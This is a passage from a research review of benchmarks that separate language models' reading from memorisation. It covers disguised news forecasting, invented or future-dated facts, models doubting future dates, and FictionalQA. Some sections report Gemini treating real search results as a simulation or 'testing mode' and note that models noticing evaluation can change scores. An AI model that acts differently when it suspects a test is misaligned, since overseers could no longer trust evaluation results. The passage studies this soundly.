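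Unfamiliar names may be harder for a model to handle even if memory plays no part. Longpre and colleagues found that T5, on questions similar to its training data, gave the substitute answer more often when the substitute was a famous person. MemoReason's version with real names and new numbers helps separate the effect of memory from the effect of unfamiliar names. The error rates below are calculated from the published counts of wrong replies to reasoning questions whose answers change.

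| Model | Real details | New numbers and dates only | All details new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 18.3% | 27.5% | 24.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 25.0% | 28.5% | 33.1% |

For Claude and Qwen, changing only the numbers and dates produced all or nearly all of the increase in errors, so unfamiliar names can't be the main cause for those models. For OLMo, more than half of the increase appeared only when the names changed too.

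Tighidet and colleagues made a similar comparison on 400 questions whose answers stay the same. New numbers and dates lowered Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy by 4.5 points, and new names alone lowered OLMo 3 7B Instruct's by 3.8. Neither change alone had a clear effect on OLMo 3 7B Think.

New numbers can lower scores for several reasons. A model may remember the real numbers and use them to check its reading, and MemoReason is meant to detect this kind of help. But the new numbers may also be harder to calculate with, as in GSM-Symbolic. Drawing them from a range around the originals limits this problem but doesn't rule it out. For example, it is easy to subtract a start date of 1960 from 1969, the year of the Moon landing, but a new pair of years could be harder to subtract. The appendix doesn't include a control for the size of the numbers like the one Długosz and colleagues used.

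Errors in the templates are another possible cause. If an annotator missed one mention of a number, the real version would still be correct, but the invented versions would contradict themselves or have the wrong gold answer. Such errors would affect every model, which fits the narrow range of the drops on reasoning questions with changing answers, from 6.5 to 8.1 points for models as different as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If memory were the main cause, the drops would probably vary more, since larger models tend to remember more facts.

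When looking up facts, six of the nine models have a shortcut rate of exactly 1.0% over 100 questions. This would result if all of a model's wrong replies to a single question matched the real answer. If it is the same question for each model, the program may have failed to change the answer in the text. One faulty question would matter little, and the audit should have caught most others. Asking people to answer a sample of both versions would show how many remain.

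If memory were responsible for the drops, texts with more frequently mentioned names might show larger ones. Tighidet and colleagues checked this for OLMo 3 7B Think by counting how often each text's names occur in the model's training data. The correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to +0.03, so there was no clear relationship. This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because nearly all the texts are about famous subjects and an average count of names is a crude measure of what a model has learned.

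Two other controls rule out simpler explanations. Adding randomness to the models' choice of words left the drop almost unchanged in the two models tested. Letting gpt-oss-20b reason for longer did not remove the drop either, which was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at both higher settings.

The results also differ from those of SynthWorlds, where Gu and colleagues found that the knowledge advantage gap disappeared once models had all the documents they needed. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because F1 probably favoured the invented names in SynthWorlds, while MemoReason uses a judge. The treatment of numbers may explain more, because MemoReason gives models new sums to work out and SynthWorlds mostly doesn't.

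## Past events in disguise and facts predicted for the future

MemoReason invents new details for texts about famous subjects. Two other benchmarks from 2026 keep more of the real material and move it in time. One gives past news events new names and dates and has models forecast what happens next. The other keeps the names of real people and organisations but reports things they might do in 2026.

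Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *SocietyBench*. Researchers who test forecasting usually have to either wait for an unknown outcome or use a known one that the model may have read about. Wang and colleagues use known outcomes, so they can score forecasts at once, and they disguise the events to keep models from remembering the outcomes. The five events are a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the US ruling that TikTok must be sold or banned, the computer maker Super Micro's struggle to stay on the Nasdaq stock exchange, and the rise in US tariffs under Donald Trump.

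For each event, a program collects web news and posts from five social media platforms and arranges them in a dated timeline. It then sets 25 forecasting dates. The model sees the timeline up to one of these dates and answers two kinds of question about what comes next:

- **Probability questions** ask how likely it is that something happens within a given period. There are 25,364 of them.
- **Date questions** ask on which day something happens. There are 3,112, of which the 2,776 about the next 90 days count towards the score.

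### Three phases of disguise

1. **Replacement.** A program replaces the names, using a separate list for each event, and adds one date offset to every date in the timeline. It looks for the longest match first, so "Super Micro Computer" becomes one new name instead of a new name followed by "Computer".
2. **Identification audit.** Three language models read the result and try to work out the original event and period. If they come too close, the program changes more names or draws a new offset, and they try again.
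3. **Repair.** A final pass compares the disguised text with the original and fixes whatever the replacements have broken, in single paragraphs, events and the story as a whole.

Wang and colleagues sort the auditors' answers into three grades and use the most successful auditor's grade. Their algorithm and their description of it differ on what happens next.

| Best answer from the three auditors | Algorithm | Description |
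|---|---|---|
| Names the specific event (HIGH) | Reject the event | Rework and audit again |
| Names only the kind of event (MID) | Rework, for up to five rounds | Release |
| Wrong (LOW) | Release | Release |

Even the algorithm lets some MID events through, because an event still at MID after the fifth round goes on to the repair phase. This is hard to avoid because a coherent story about import duties is recognisably about trade policy whatever the countries are called. But the kind of event can be a strong clue to the real event, since few countries have raised tariffs on most of their trading partners at once, and few video apps have faced a choice between a sale and a ban. Wang and colleagues don't report which grades their five events received.

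Another weakness is that the repair pass works from the original text and runs after the audit, so it could restore a clue that no auditor would see.

### Why the offset is at most 180 days

Wang and colleagues shift each event's date by a number of days chosen uniformly at random, from 180 days earlier to 180 days later. They argue that this range spans two seasons and a full quarterly reporting cycle, so a model can't simply recall the date, but references to the seasons still make sense.

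Shifting a date far enough to hide the real event can conflict with keeping the event in the right season. A shift of six months puts a winter event in summer, while a shift of a week hides very little. With no minimum shift, about one in six randomly drawn dates falls within 30 days of the real one, and among five events there is about a 60% chance that at least one does. *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a study of economic forecasting with language models, avoids the seasonal problem by changing only the year.

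A shift of half a year is also small compared with the length of some of the events. The forecasting dates in the tariff story span 2,930 days, or about eight years, so the disguised story still takes place in roughly the right years.

### What the models scored

For probability questions, let *p* be the model's probability and *y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

Score = 100 × (1 − weighted average of |*p* − *y*|)

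Questions about the near future and questions with longer periods count for more. A model that always answers 50% scores exactly 50. For date questions, the score depends on the size of the error within a 30-day block. If an event happens on day 20 and the model predicts day 15, it scores about 67.

| Model | Probability | Date | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.9 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
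| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5 | 64.9 | 63.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 75.0, halfway between the anchor of 50 and a perfect score. The anchor is probably too low for the date questions. Wang and colleagues say that always guessing the middle of the correct 30-day block would score about 50. By their own formula, this strategy would never score below 50, and would score about 62 if the events were spread evenly over each block. The three weakest models scored 62.6 to 64.9, so their scores may reflect little skill, although the guessing strategy requires knowing the correct block.

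The probability score also rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who rightly believes something is 70% likely can expect 58 points for answering 70% but 70 points for answering 100%. Claude's low score may therefore come partly from caution. Wang and colleagues also tried two standard formulas that reward honest probabilities, and report that the models' ranking stayed the same.

### Does a gain of one point mean little memory?

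To check the disguise, Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates. The probability score rose by only 1.0 point on average, and they conclude that the models' judgements do not depend on memorised identities. But the gain would also be small if the models had recognised the events despite the disguise, because they could then have used the same memorised information in both versions.

In a study of financial forecasting, *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, dates and price movements from news about large US companies. They then asked models to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same sector. The commercial models succeeded in 62% to 74% of 400 cases, while a guess based only on how much news each company usually gets would succeed in 28%. Yet restoring the names did not improve the forecasts of d1-ultra, the model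 that recognised the most companies, so the lack of improvement did not mean that the disguise had worked.

Models can also name a disguised event without four candidates to choose from, which is harder. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o transcripts of calls between companies and investors, with names, numbers, places and dates masked. The model identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and got the quarter and year right for 93.2% of the Apple calls. It also recognised Ethan Allen, a much less famous furniture company, from a passage about production delays and an order from abroad.

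Masking seems to work better when the material contains little except numbers. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, hid the names and dates in Chinese share-price data and had ten models try to recover them in 200 cases. The best model succeeded in only 1.5% of cases, where success meant having the stock among its first five guesses and the date within seven trading days. SocietyBench's timelines are much more like the transcripts than the price data, so the models tested on it probably recognised at least some of the events.

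However, a model can recognise an event without recalling how each question about it turned out. The six models averaged about 67 on the disguised probability questions. If the check covered all of them, they averaged about 68 with the real names and dates shown. A model that recalled the outcomes and used them would score close to 100, so the models either recalled few of the relevant details or made little use of them. Many of the questions concern periods as short as a week, and a model could easily have learned that a tariff took effect but not the week it was announced.

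This limits the role of memory without ruling it out. A simple rule that answers with the rate of similar events in the timeline scores 53.8, and memory could explain some of the 13-point gap between that score and the models' average. GPT-5.5 may also remember more than the other models, which an average gain of 1.0 could hide.

The gain could also be the net result of opposing effects. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that masking made GPT-4o-mini worse at predicting credit downgrades even for calls after its training cut-off, when it could not have memorized the outcomes. Names provide useful context, since a plan to lay off 10,000 people may mean trouble at a failing retailer but good cost control at a profitable technology company. By contrast, Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which masked headlines gave better forecasts than the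 originals, perhaps because the names had distracted the model.

A model's reasoning can also change greatly while its score stays similar. Zhu and colleagues tested one model as a trader, and with real names and dates it lost 2.11% in the median run and often justified its choices by a company's reputation. It lost 1.83% when both were masked, and reasoned from the numbers instead.

For date questions, Wang and colleagues instead scored the models' answers against the real dates, and the scores collapsed. This shows that the models followed the dates in the text rather than copying remembered ones. It also suggests that the offsets were large enough to matter. But a model that recognised the TikTok story could still use the intervals it remembered between events, because the offset doesn't change them.

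Researchers could test this better by asking each model to name the event behind each timeline, then comparing its scores on the events it recognised and the events it didn't. They could also restore the names and the dates separately, as Zhu and colleagues do. To measure memory, they could ask about the outcomes directly. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses a prompt that instructs the model to answer only from what it recalls about a company on a certain date, and otherwise to reply "unknown". Wang and colleagues list stronger anonymisation as a next step.

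### What automatic name removal misses

*Knowledgeless Language Models*, the July 2026 study of models trained on text without real names, used a standard program to label people, places, organisations and other named things, and replaced each with a placeholder such as "PERSON184". The researchers then checked 50 documents by hand and estimated that the program had missed 10% to 13% of the mentions, missing rare names more often than common ones.

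That was good enough for training data. They trained versions of a small model on data with different shares of the detected names masked, then tested them without documents.

| Share of detected names masked in training | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Half | 20.9% |
| Three quarters | 9.0% |
| All | 2.9% |

Masking half the names left well over half of the accuracy, so partial masking lowers accuracy much less than one might expect. Part of the drop may also come from the test itself, because the researchers usually mask the names in the questions too, which makes it impossible to answer a question such as where a person was born.

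A benchmark needs stricter masking than training data does, because one missed name can give away a whole story. If a program has a 10% chance of missing each mention, independently of the others, a text with 20 mentions has an 88% chance of containing at least one real name. SocietyBench's name lists and auditors should catch many of the missed names.

Finding every name would still not be enough to disguise an event. The program in *Knowledgeless Language Models* leaves dates, numbers and descriptions unchanged, such as the earlier description of the 44th US president. It also gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, because it can't match names that refer to the same man. This does little harm in training data, but in a multi-hop question it could break the link between two documents. Descriptions are the harder problem for disguised news, because they are often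 the story itself. A program can rename TikTok, but removing the foreign owner, the deadline and the threatened ban would also remove what the model is supposed to forecast.

### Predicting facts instead of hiding them

Events that haven't happened yet need no disguise. Amalvy and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Known Facts*, used a program to predict 4,209 facts for 2026 and had a language model report them as news. They wanted to test systems that turn text into database entries with a subject, a relation, an object and a date. In one entry, Jacques Jones joins the Belgian football club K.V.C. Westerlo on 11 January 2026, and the supporting text reports the move as breaking news.

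The predictions start from YAGO 4.5, a cleaned-up part of Wikidata that covers events up to 2023. For each fact, the program goes through these steps:

1. It picks a relation, such as joining a team, according to how often each relation occurred in 2022.
2. It picks four subjects at random from those that the database's schema allows. A schema is a set of rules about which kinds of thing can have which relations. It prevents the city of Taipei, for example, from becoming somebody's doctoral adviser.
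3. A forecasting system called TLogic proposes objects for each subject.
4. The program discards objects of the wrong type and keeps the fact in which TLogic has the most confidence.

The program also checks that nobody leaves a post they never held or starts a new one while still holding the old one. It works through 2026 day by day and adds each prediction to the database, so that later predictions build on earlier ones.

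TLogic learns its rules from chains of past facts. For example, it might learn that a footballer who leaves a country's under-19 team joins its under-21 team. A rule's confidence is the share of past cases in which it held, so a rule that held in 50 of 200 cases has a confidence of 0.25. When Amalvy and Huang tested TLogic on known facts they had held back, the right object was among its first ten suggestions 43% of the time. This is a modest result, but their facts only need to be plausible.

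The schema is a weak test of plausibility, though. It distinguishes types of entity, such as footballers and cities, but none of the filters checks whether a footballer has retired.

Llama-3.3-70B then wrote a short newspaper-style text for each fact, and 852 longer texts with two to four related facts. All of this cost less than $10. Amalvy and Huang read 50 of the longer texts and found 41 free of contradictions. One of their printed examples is dated 2 January 2026 but uses the past tense to describe transfers that take place between 6 and 10 January.

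### Why scores were lower on the predicted facts

For comparison, Amalvy and Huang had Llama write texts about real facts from 2022 in the same way. They matched the two sets by relation and time of year, then tested the small model Mistral-7B, both alone and as part of an extraction system called EDC. In EDC, Mistral-7B extracts the facts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo helps match their relations to those in the database. The table shows F1 under the strictest matching rule.

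| System | Facts per text | Real facts, 2022 | Predicted facts, 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDC | 1 | 72.9 | 70.1 | −2.8 |
| EDC | 2 to 4 | 85.3 | 84.3 | −1.0 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 1 | 67.9 | 61.9 | −6.0 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 2 to 4 | 84.2 | 83.0 | −1.1 |

Only the differences for single facts are statistically significant. Amalvy and Huang attribute most of the drop to memory, arguing that because they matched the two sets, only the underlying facts can explain the difference. That may be so, but the facts differ in ways other than whether a model has seen them.

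One difference is the year, since a model may handle dates in its future less well. Amalvy and Huang tested this by giving the real facts 2026 dates. Mistral-7B on its own lost 2.0 points, a third of its total drop. The full EDC system lost 0.7 points, which was not significant, so the year explains little of its drop.

The program is also equally likely to choose any eligible subject, whereas real news repeatedly covers people who are active and well known. The predicted facts are therefore likely to involve more obscure names, which a small model may copy less reliably. Some of the predicted combinations may also be odd, such as a player joining a club in the wrong country or even the wrong sport, which makes it harder to guess which name is the club.

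A simple control would be to swap the clubs among the real facts from 2022, which would keep the names and dates but make the facts new. If scores hardly fell, the earlier drop would probably come from the choice of names. If they fell as much as before, memory or odd combinations would be the better explanation. Testing more models would also help, since all these results depend on one model from 2023.

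### When the predicted date arrives

As of December 2026, most of the predicted dates have passed. The gold answers are still valid, because an extraction system has to report what the text contains, whether or not it is true. But the passing of those dates can change what the score measures.

If a prediction comes true, later models may learn the fact from real news and answer the test item from memory. This should be rare, because the person, the organisation and the day would all have to match. A partial match, such as the right club but the wrong month, is more likely and could help a model with part of the answer.

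Contradiction is probably the bigger problem. If the real Jacques Jones signed for another club, a later model might have learned that and rely less on the text. A low score could then come from a conflict between the text and the model's training data, as some of Mistral-Nemo's errors on AntiLeakBench did. Some of the predictions may also have been false from the start. The source data ends in 2023, so the program can generate a text in which a player leaves a club in 2026 when he actually left in 2024, and a model trained in 2025 may have learned the real date.

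A closed-book test also can't reuse the facts, because a model that correctly denied the transfer would be marked wrong. Unlike stories about Corvin Drast, these texts make false claims about real people.

Amalvy and Huang note that others can use their method to produce a new set for any future year, but the program would need a newer database each time. If it started from 2023 data, a set for 2030 would depend on seven years of predicted careers, and more of these would conflict with what models know about the real careers.

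## How models react to dates they take to be in the future

Some benchmark texts contain future dates, such as that of the 2027 award in SynthWorlds. If a model treats a text as unreliable because of such a date, a reading test partly measures that reaction.

Google's Gemini 3 rejected even the real date. In November 2025, a day before the model's release, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it kept answering that the year was 2024, dismissed his evidence and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data went only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised.

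### Real news that Gemini read as fiction

The problem persisted even with web access. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) quotes parts of the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote before answering questions in February 2026, when it had search results in its context.

| Question | How the reasoning treated the search results |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | As "alternate reality or satire", because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term |
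| Which language models are at the frontier? | As speculation about "future" models such as GPT-5.2, which was already on sale |
| Did the vice president host a talk show from the White House? | As simulated results, in a test of how it handles information about the future |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | As a request for predictions, a wrongly set clock or a "testing mode" |

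In the third case, the prompt gave the correct current date, and the reasoning counted this as further evidence of a test.

According to jefftk, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of reasoning about what it took to be a hypothetical world. That reasoning could lower scores on benchmarks that limit the length of replies, as PhantomWiki does.

In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a Wired journalist asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." ChatGPT was denying an event that the question took for granted, unlike Gemini, which had doubted documents it had read. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* notes that Wired considered the denial normal for a model whose training data ends before the event. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t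 be trusted with breaking news* reports that Perplexity also got it wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

### A test with 800 documents from 2026

These are all single conversations. The largest test of date disbelief is in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, from June 2026. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. The researchers wrote 800 prompts asking for a summary of a document dated 2026. Another model flagged each response that expressed doubt, in the answer or the reasoning before it, that the year was really 2026.

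Gemini 3 Flash often showed such doubt after fine-tuning, while the open model Olmo 3 did not. The difference between companies may be smaller than this suggests. In a quick test by a commenter on Google DeepMind's post, two of Google's open Gemma models showed doubt about the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did.

To find the cause, the researchers then trained Gemini 3 Flash, as it was before fine-tuning, on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts, changing only which model had written the example answers. The doubt appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, but not with Olmo's usual answers, which came from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Answers from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 gave results similar to those from Olmo's usual answers.

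In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the example answer from Gemini, Olmo or both mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts was enough to produce the doubt, and using Olmo's for only those prompts removed it. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect, so the remaining Gemini answers must also have encouraged the doubt in some way.

All these versions started from the same pre-trained model and had been trained on the same text up to the same date, so an early cut-off can't fully explain the disbelief. A model's reaction to a date beyond its training data also depends on the example answers it learned to imitate, so two models with equal reading ability could get different scores on a document from 2027. Later training may not reduce the disbelief. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Gemini models that had only been fine-tuned behaved much like the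 released versions on a range of other tests, including how often they noticed that they were being evaluated.

The 800-prompt test counts expressions of doubt, whether or not the summary was accurate, so it does not measure how much disbelief lowers scores. Amalvy and Huang come closest to measuring this, and they found a small drop after moving real facts to 2026. Their model answered without step-by-step reasoning, so it had little opportunity to raise doubts and then abandon an answer.

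### How a model works out what year it is

Unless someone gives a language model the current date, it can only infer the date from its training data, where events up to a certain year mostly appear in the past tense and later ones appear as plans or predictions. A report that describes 2027 in the past tense differs from nearly everything about 2027 in that data, except fiction.

The Stanford researchers behind *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measured this inference in two ways. One uses verb tense. They gave a model the opening "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of the next words, then repeated this for other years. The implied present is the first year *y* for which

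P(was or were | *y*) < P(is, are or will | *y*).

Across 13 models without fine-tuning, the implied present was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The other method is to ask directly for the current year, in ten different wordings. The open model OLMo 2 gave inconsistent answers before fine-tuning and always answered 2023 afterwards.

The two measures, the year a model gives as the current one and the year its verb tenses imply, agree until someone tries to change the year. The researchers put a sentence such as "The current year is 2058" in the prompt, using every year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model that they had trained with such sentences gave the prompt's year as the current one 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The year its tenses implied always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

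Newer models had the same problem to different degrees. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both always repeated the stated year, but Qwen3.5-9B used a tense that matched it only 1.1% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B did so 53.3% of the time, which was the best result. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years worked little better, since only one of eight models used a tense that matched the intended year.

So a model told that today is 5 December 2065 might repeat that date correctly and still write about 2048 as if it were in the future. But choosing a verb after a three-word opening is very different from reading a document, and the researchers did not test whether the mismatch causes reading errors.

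### Where the future date appears

A date can be in the future for everyone, or only for a model whose training data ends before it. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of human-written puzzles, lists the developers' stated training cut-offs for nine recent models. Six are 30 April 2026 or earlier, and the other three are in June 2026. A true news story from October 2026 therefore postdates all nine cut-offs, even though its date has passed.

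Where the date appears also matters. Suppose it is December 2026 and a benchmark maker has moved the original Vienna dates by 222 years instead of 60, so that Corvin Drast occupies Brelmark in 2027. The gold answer in each row is "Corvin Drast".

| Place of the future date | What the model receives | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| In the document | Document: "Corvin Drast occupied Brelmark in 2027." Question: "Who occupied Brelmark?" | The tense is wrong, because 2027 has not begun. The sentence looks like a misprint, a story or a test. |
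| In the question | The same document. Question: "Who occupied Brelmark in 2027?" | The question also assumes that the event has happened, so it seems to have a false premise. |
| As the stated present | The same document and question, after the sentence "Today is 5 December 2028." | The tense is now right, but the stated date conflicts with the year the model learned in training. |

In the second row, a model that replies "2027 hasn't happened yet" is right about the real world but gets no marks. Developers have reason to train models to reply this way. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) describes how to train models to reason as if they knew nothing after a given date. Its grading rules allow a model to say that a later event was planned ("Drast is due to occupy Brelmark in 2027"), but not that it was completed ("Drast occupied Brelmark in 2027"). This is sensible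 for forecasting, but a model that applied the same rule to a test document would reject the gold answer.

Distrust of future dates can also gain a model marks on some questions. NeoQA offers "Unanswerable" as an option, so a model that chose it whenever a story was set in the future would lose marks on the answerable questions and gain them on the rest. It would look cautious, but it would be declining because of the date rather than missing evidence.

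### How much the date in the system prompt changes scores

Researchers have measured the third case, the stated present, much more thoroughly than the other two. Many chat models receive the current date in the system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message. Software often inserts the date automatically, so a researcher who repeats a test a week later may unknowingly send a different prompt.

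*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with every date in 2024 and kept everything else the same. A model had checked that none of the questions depended on the date. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between a model's scores on its best and worst dates.

| Benchmark | Subject | Average of nine models | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.5 | 2.5 |
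| MMLU | General knowledge | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 7.8 | 14.4 |

Translation quality, the team's sixth test, also changed with the date. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 changed too when they tested it on seven consecutive days in December 2025, varying by up to 4 points on GPQA. They ran each day's test twice and got the same score both times.

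The best and worst scores among several hundred dates will differ by more than the scores for two typical dates. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was about half a point, a quarter of the gap between its best and worst dates. Some of the tests also seem to have been small. Eight of the nine GSM8K differences are exact multiples of 1/132, so the test apparently used about 132 of the 1,319 questions. The average gap of 7.8 points would then come from about ten questions.

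The date seems to act as random noise rather than as information about time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that helped models in general. For a typical model and benchmark, scores showed no trend over the year (median correlation 0.02). A given date moved two models' scores on the same benchmark in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Rewording the system prompt changed Llama's accuracy as much as changing the date did. The date mostly affected questions on which a model was already unsure.

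Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, looked at individual questions instead of total scores. They tested six open models on 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Switching the date changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the score moved by a median of only 2.3 points. Moving the date by a single day changed 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once.

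Changes of this size have little effect on an average over thousands of questions, but they make claims about particular questions unreliable. If a researcher runs the real version of a question on Monday and the invented version on Tuesday, some of the differences between the answers will come from the date. Researchers should therefore run both versions under the same date.

### Dates far from the present

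Ordinary dates did not cause a statistically significant loss in any of the six models. Zahran and colleagues also used a program to search about 3.7 million dates, from year 0 to 9999, for the ones that disturbed a model most. A date in 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 36.5 points, and one in 1342 lowered its GSM8K score by 28.1 points.

The Llama models often refused to answer when given such dates. The reason given in one refusal was that "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". For Llama 3.2 3B, refusals made up 61% of the answers that went from right to wrong on two of the benchmarks. These refusals resemble Gemini's disbelief, and Llama's system prompt probably makes them more likely because it shows the model's knowledge cut-off directly above the current date.

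However, the damage depended more on particular combinations of day, month and year than on distance from the present. Most of the damaging dates were in the past, including some in 1941 and 1963. When the researchers kept the day at 14 July and changed only the year, no year up to 9999 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 5.2 points on either benchmark. The other four models had no significant losses even under the worst dates the search found, although their system prompts also include a cut-off.

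Stating that the year is 2065 would therefore probably not ruin a test, at least for models like these. But the questions in this experiment had nothing to do with time, and the stated date could do more harm when the documents contain many dates to compare it with.

### Which remedies work

**Stating the present date** is the easiest remedy, and a true date is realistic because chat products also state it. The evidence for it is mixed. It reliably changes the year that some models report but hardly changes their tenses, and in one conversation it made Gemini more suspicious. For a document about 2027, it helps only if the stated date is false, which makes the tense correct but makes the date itself strange.

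A prompt can deal with disbelief more directly by declaring the text fictional or making it the model's only source. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts the real world, for example by stating that crabs have never existed. The guide recommends telling the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session. Its sample instruction also forbids common sense and inference, which would be a bad idea for multi-hop questions. Google Cloud warns elsewhere that a broad ban on inference can stop the model from doing basic arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document.

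The guide gives no test results, and such instructions don't always work. Mistral-Nemo sometimes chose outdated answers on AntiLeakBench despite being given one. A label such as "this story is invented" might work better than an instruction, but it makes the test less realistic, because real documents such as company reports don't carry one. With the label, the model also doesn't have to decide whether to trust the text, as it would with a real document.

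Past dates are the best choice when the story allows them, because they remove the wrong tense and the false premise. RepLiQA's ransomware attack of October 2023, for example, raises neither problem for a model tested today. Apart from possible anachronisms, the main drawback is that a model may doubt a major recent event that is absent from its training data. A war in 2015 that no newspaper reported is about as hard to believe as one in 2027, so invented events in recent years should be small and local, as they are in many ordinary documents.

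Changing "occupied" to "will occupy" would also correct the tense, but the document would then be a prediction, and a question about what happened would no longer have an answer.

**Running each item under several dates** is realistic, because people use models all year, but nine dates take nine times as much computing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the system prompt where possible, and otherwise fixing and reporting it. Zahran and colleagues also recommend fixing and reporting the date, and found that none of eleven widely used evaluation systems fixes it by default. A fixed date makes a result repeatable, but it may favor one model over another. Averaging over several dates gives a better estimate of a model's usual score, but it can't correct for disbelief, because a document about 2027 is still strange under any true date in 2026.

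An experiment could test how much models' disbelief of future dates affects their scores. SynthWorlds' method could produce the same documents with two different date offsets, one that puts every event in the past and one that puts many in the future. The names, questions and wording would stay the same, so a lower score on the second set would come from the dates. The experiment would have to leave out pages about technology, because shifting them to earlier dates makes them anachronistic.

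The researchers could also flag every response that doubts the date, as Google DeepMind did, and compare accuracy with and without doubt. This would help show how accuracy changes when a model suspects a test. Suspicion doesn't always lower a score, because a model that treats the prompt as a simulation may answer strictly from the document, which is what a reading test rewards. The same model may then be less likely to follow a real report that contradicts its memory. Strange details other than dates, such as PhantomWiki's broadcast engineer born in 989, could have the same effect.

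## What happens once a fictional benchmark is published (FictionalQA)

Developers gather training text from the web, so once researchers publish a benchmark there, later models may train on its invented facts before being tested on them, whatever dates the stories carry. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on documents they had created about invented events, then tested the models with questions about those events.

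### What FictionalQA contains

GPT-4o wrote the material in four stages:

1. **Seeds.** It wrote 100 short premises. Each prompt supplied a year and some random words, to keep the premises from resembling each other, and told the model to avoid science fiction.
2. **Outlines.** It expanded each premise into a structured list of people, places, times and events.
3. **Documents.** It turned each outline into 15 documents, 1,500 in all. Each set has five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.
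4. **Questions.** It wrote five questions per document, 7,500 in all. One asks for the entrepreneur behind some AI-driven ice cream carts (Lila Sorvino).

GPT-4o then tried to answer every question twice, first without the document and then with it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues dropped the questions the model got right without the document, along with exact duplicates, which left 3,036. They did not filter by the results of the second attempt, so the set still includes questions that GPT-4o got wrong even with the document.

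For the main tests, a small Llama model picked three wrong options for each question from the answers to other questions. It often picked poor ones. For the question of who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". The check in which GPT-4o answered without documents couldn't have revealed this problem, because it took place before the options existed.

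### What the models learned

The team trained Llama and Gemma models on 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models never saw the questions in training, but their multiple-choice accuracy rose within 500 training steps, or fewer than five passes through the fictional documents. Larger models improved more, and the best levelled off at around 50%.

The models began to recall documents word for word later. The researchers tested this by giving a model the beginning of a document and checking whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. During the first few passes, the models also got better at predicting related documents that they hadn't trained on. With more repetition they got worse at this, while their recall of the training documents kept improving. When fiction made up half or all of the training text, the models seemed to start reciting it without first improving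 on related documents.

Varied wording appeared to help models answer the questions. Models trained only on the outlines, which state each fact in its plainest form, soon predicted the outlines almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. Models trained on the full documents did better, even when the team left out all the news articles or all the blog posts. However, the outline experiment used only about 66 outlines, while the main experiments used about 1,000 documents. The models therefore trained on each outline many more times than on each document, and the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more text.

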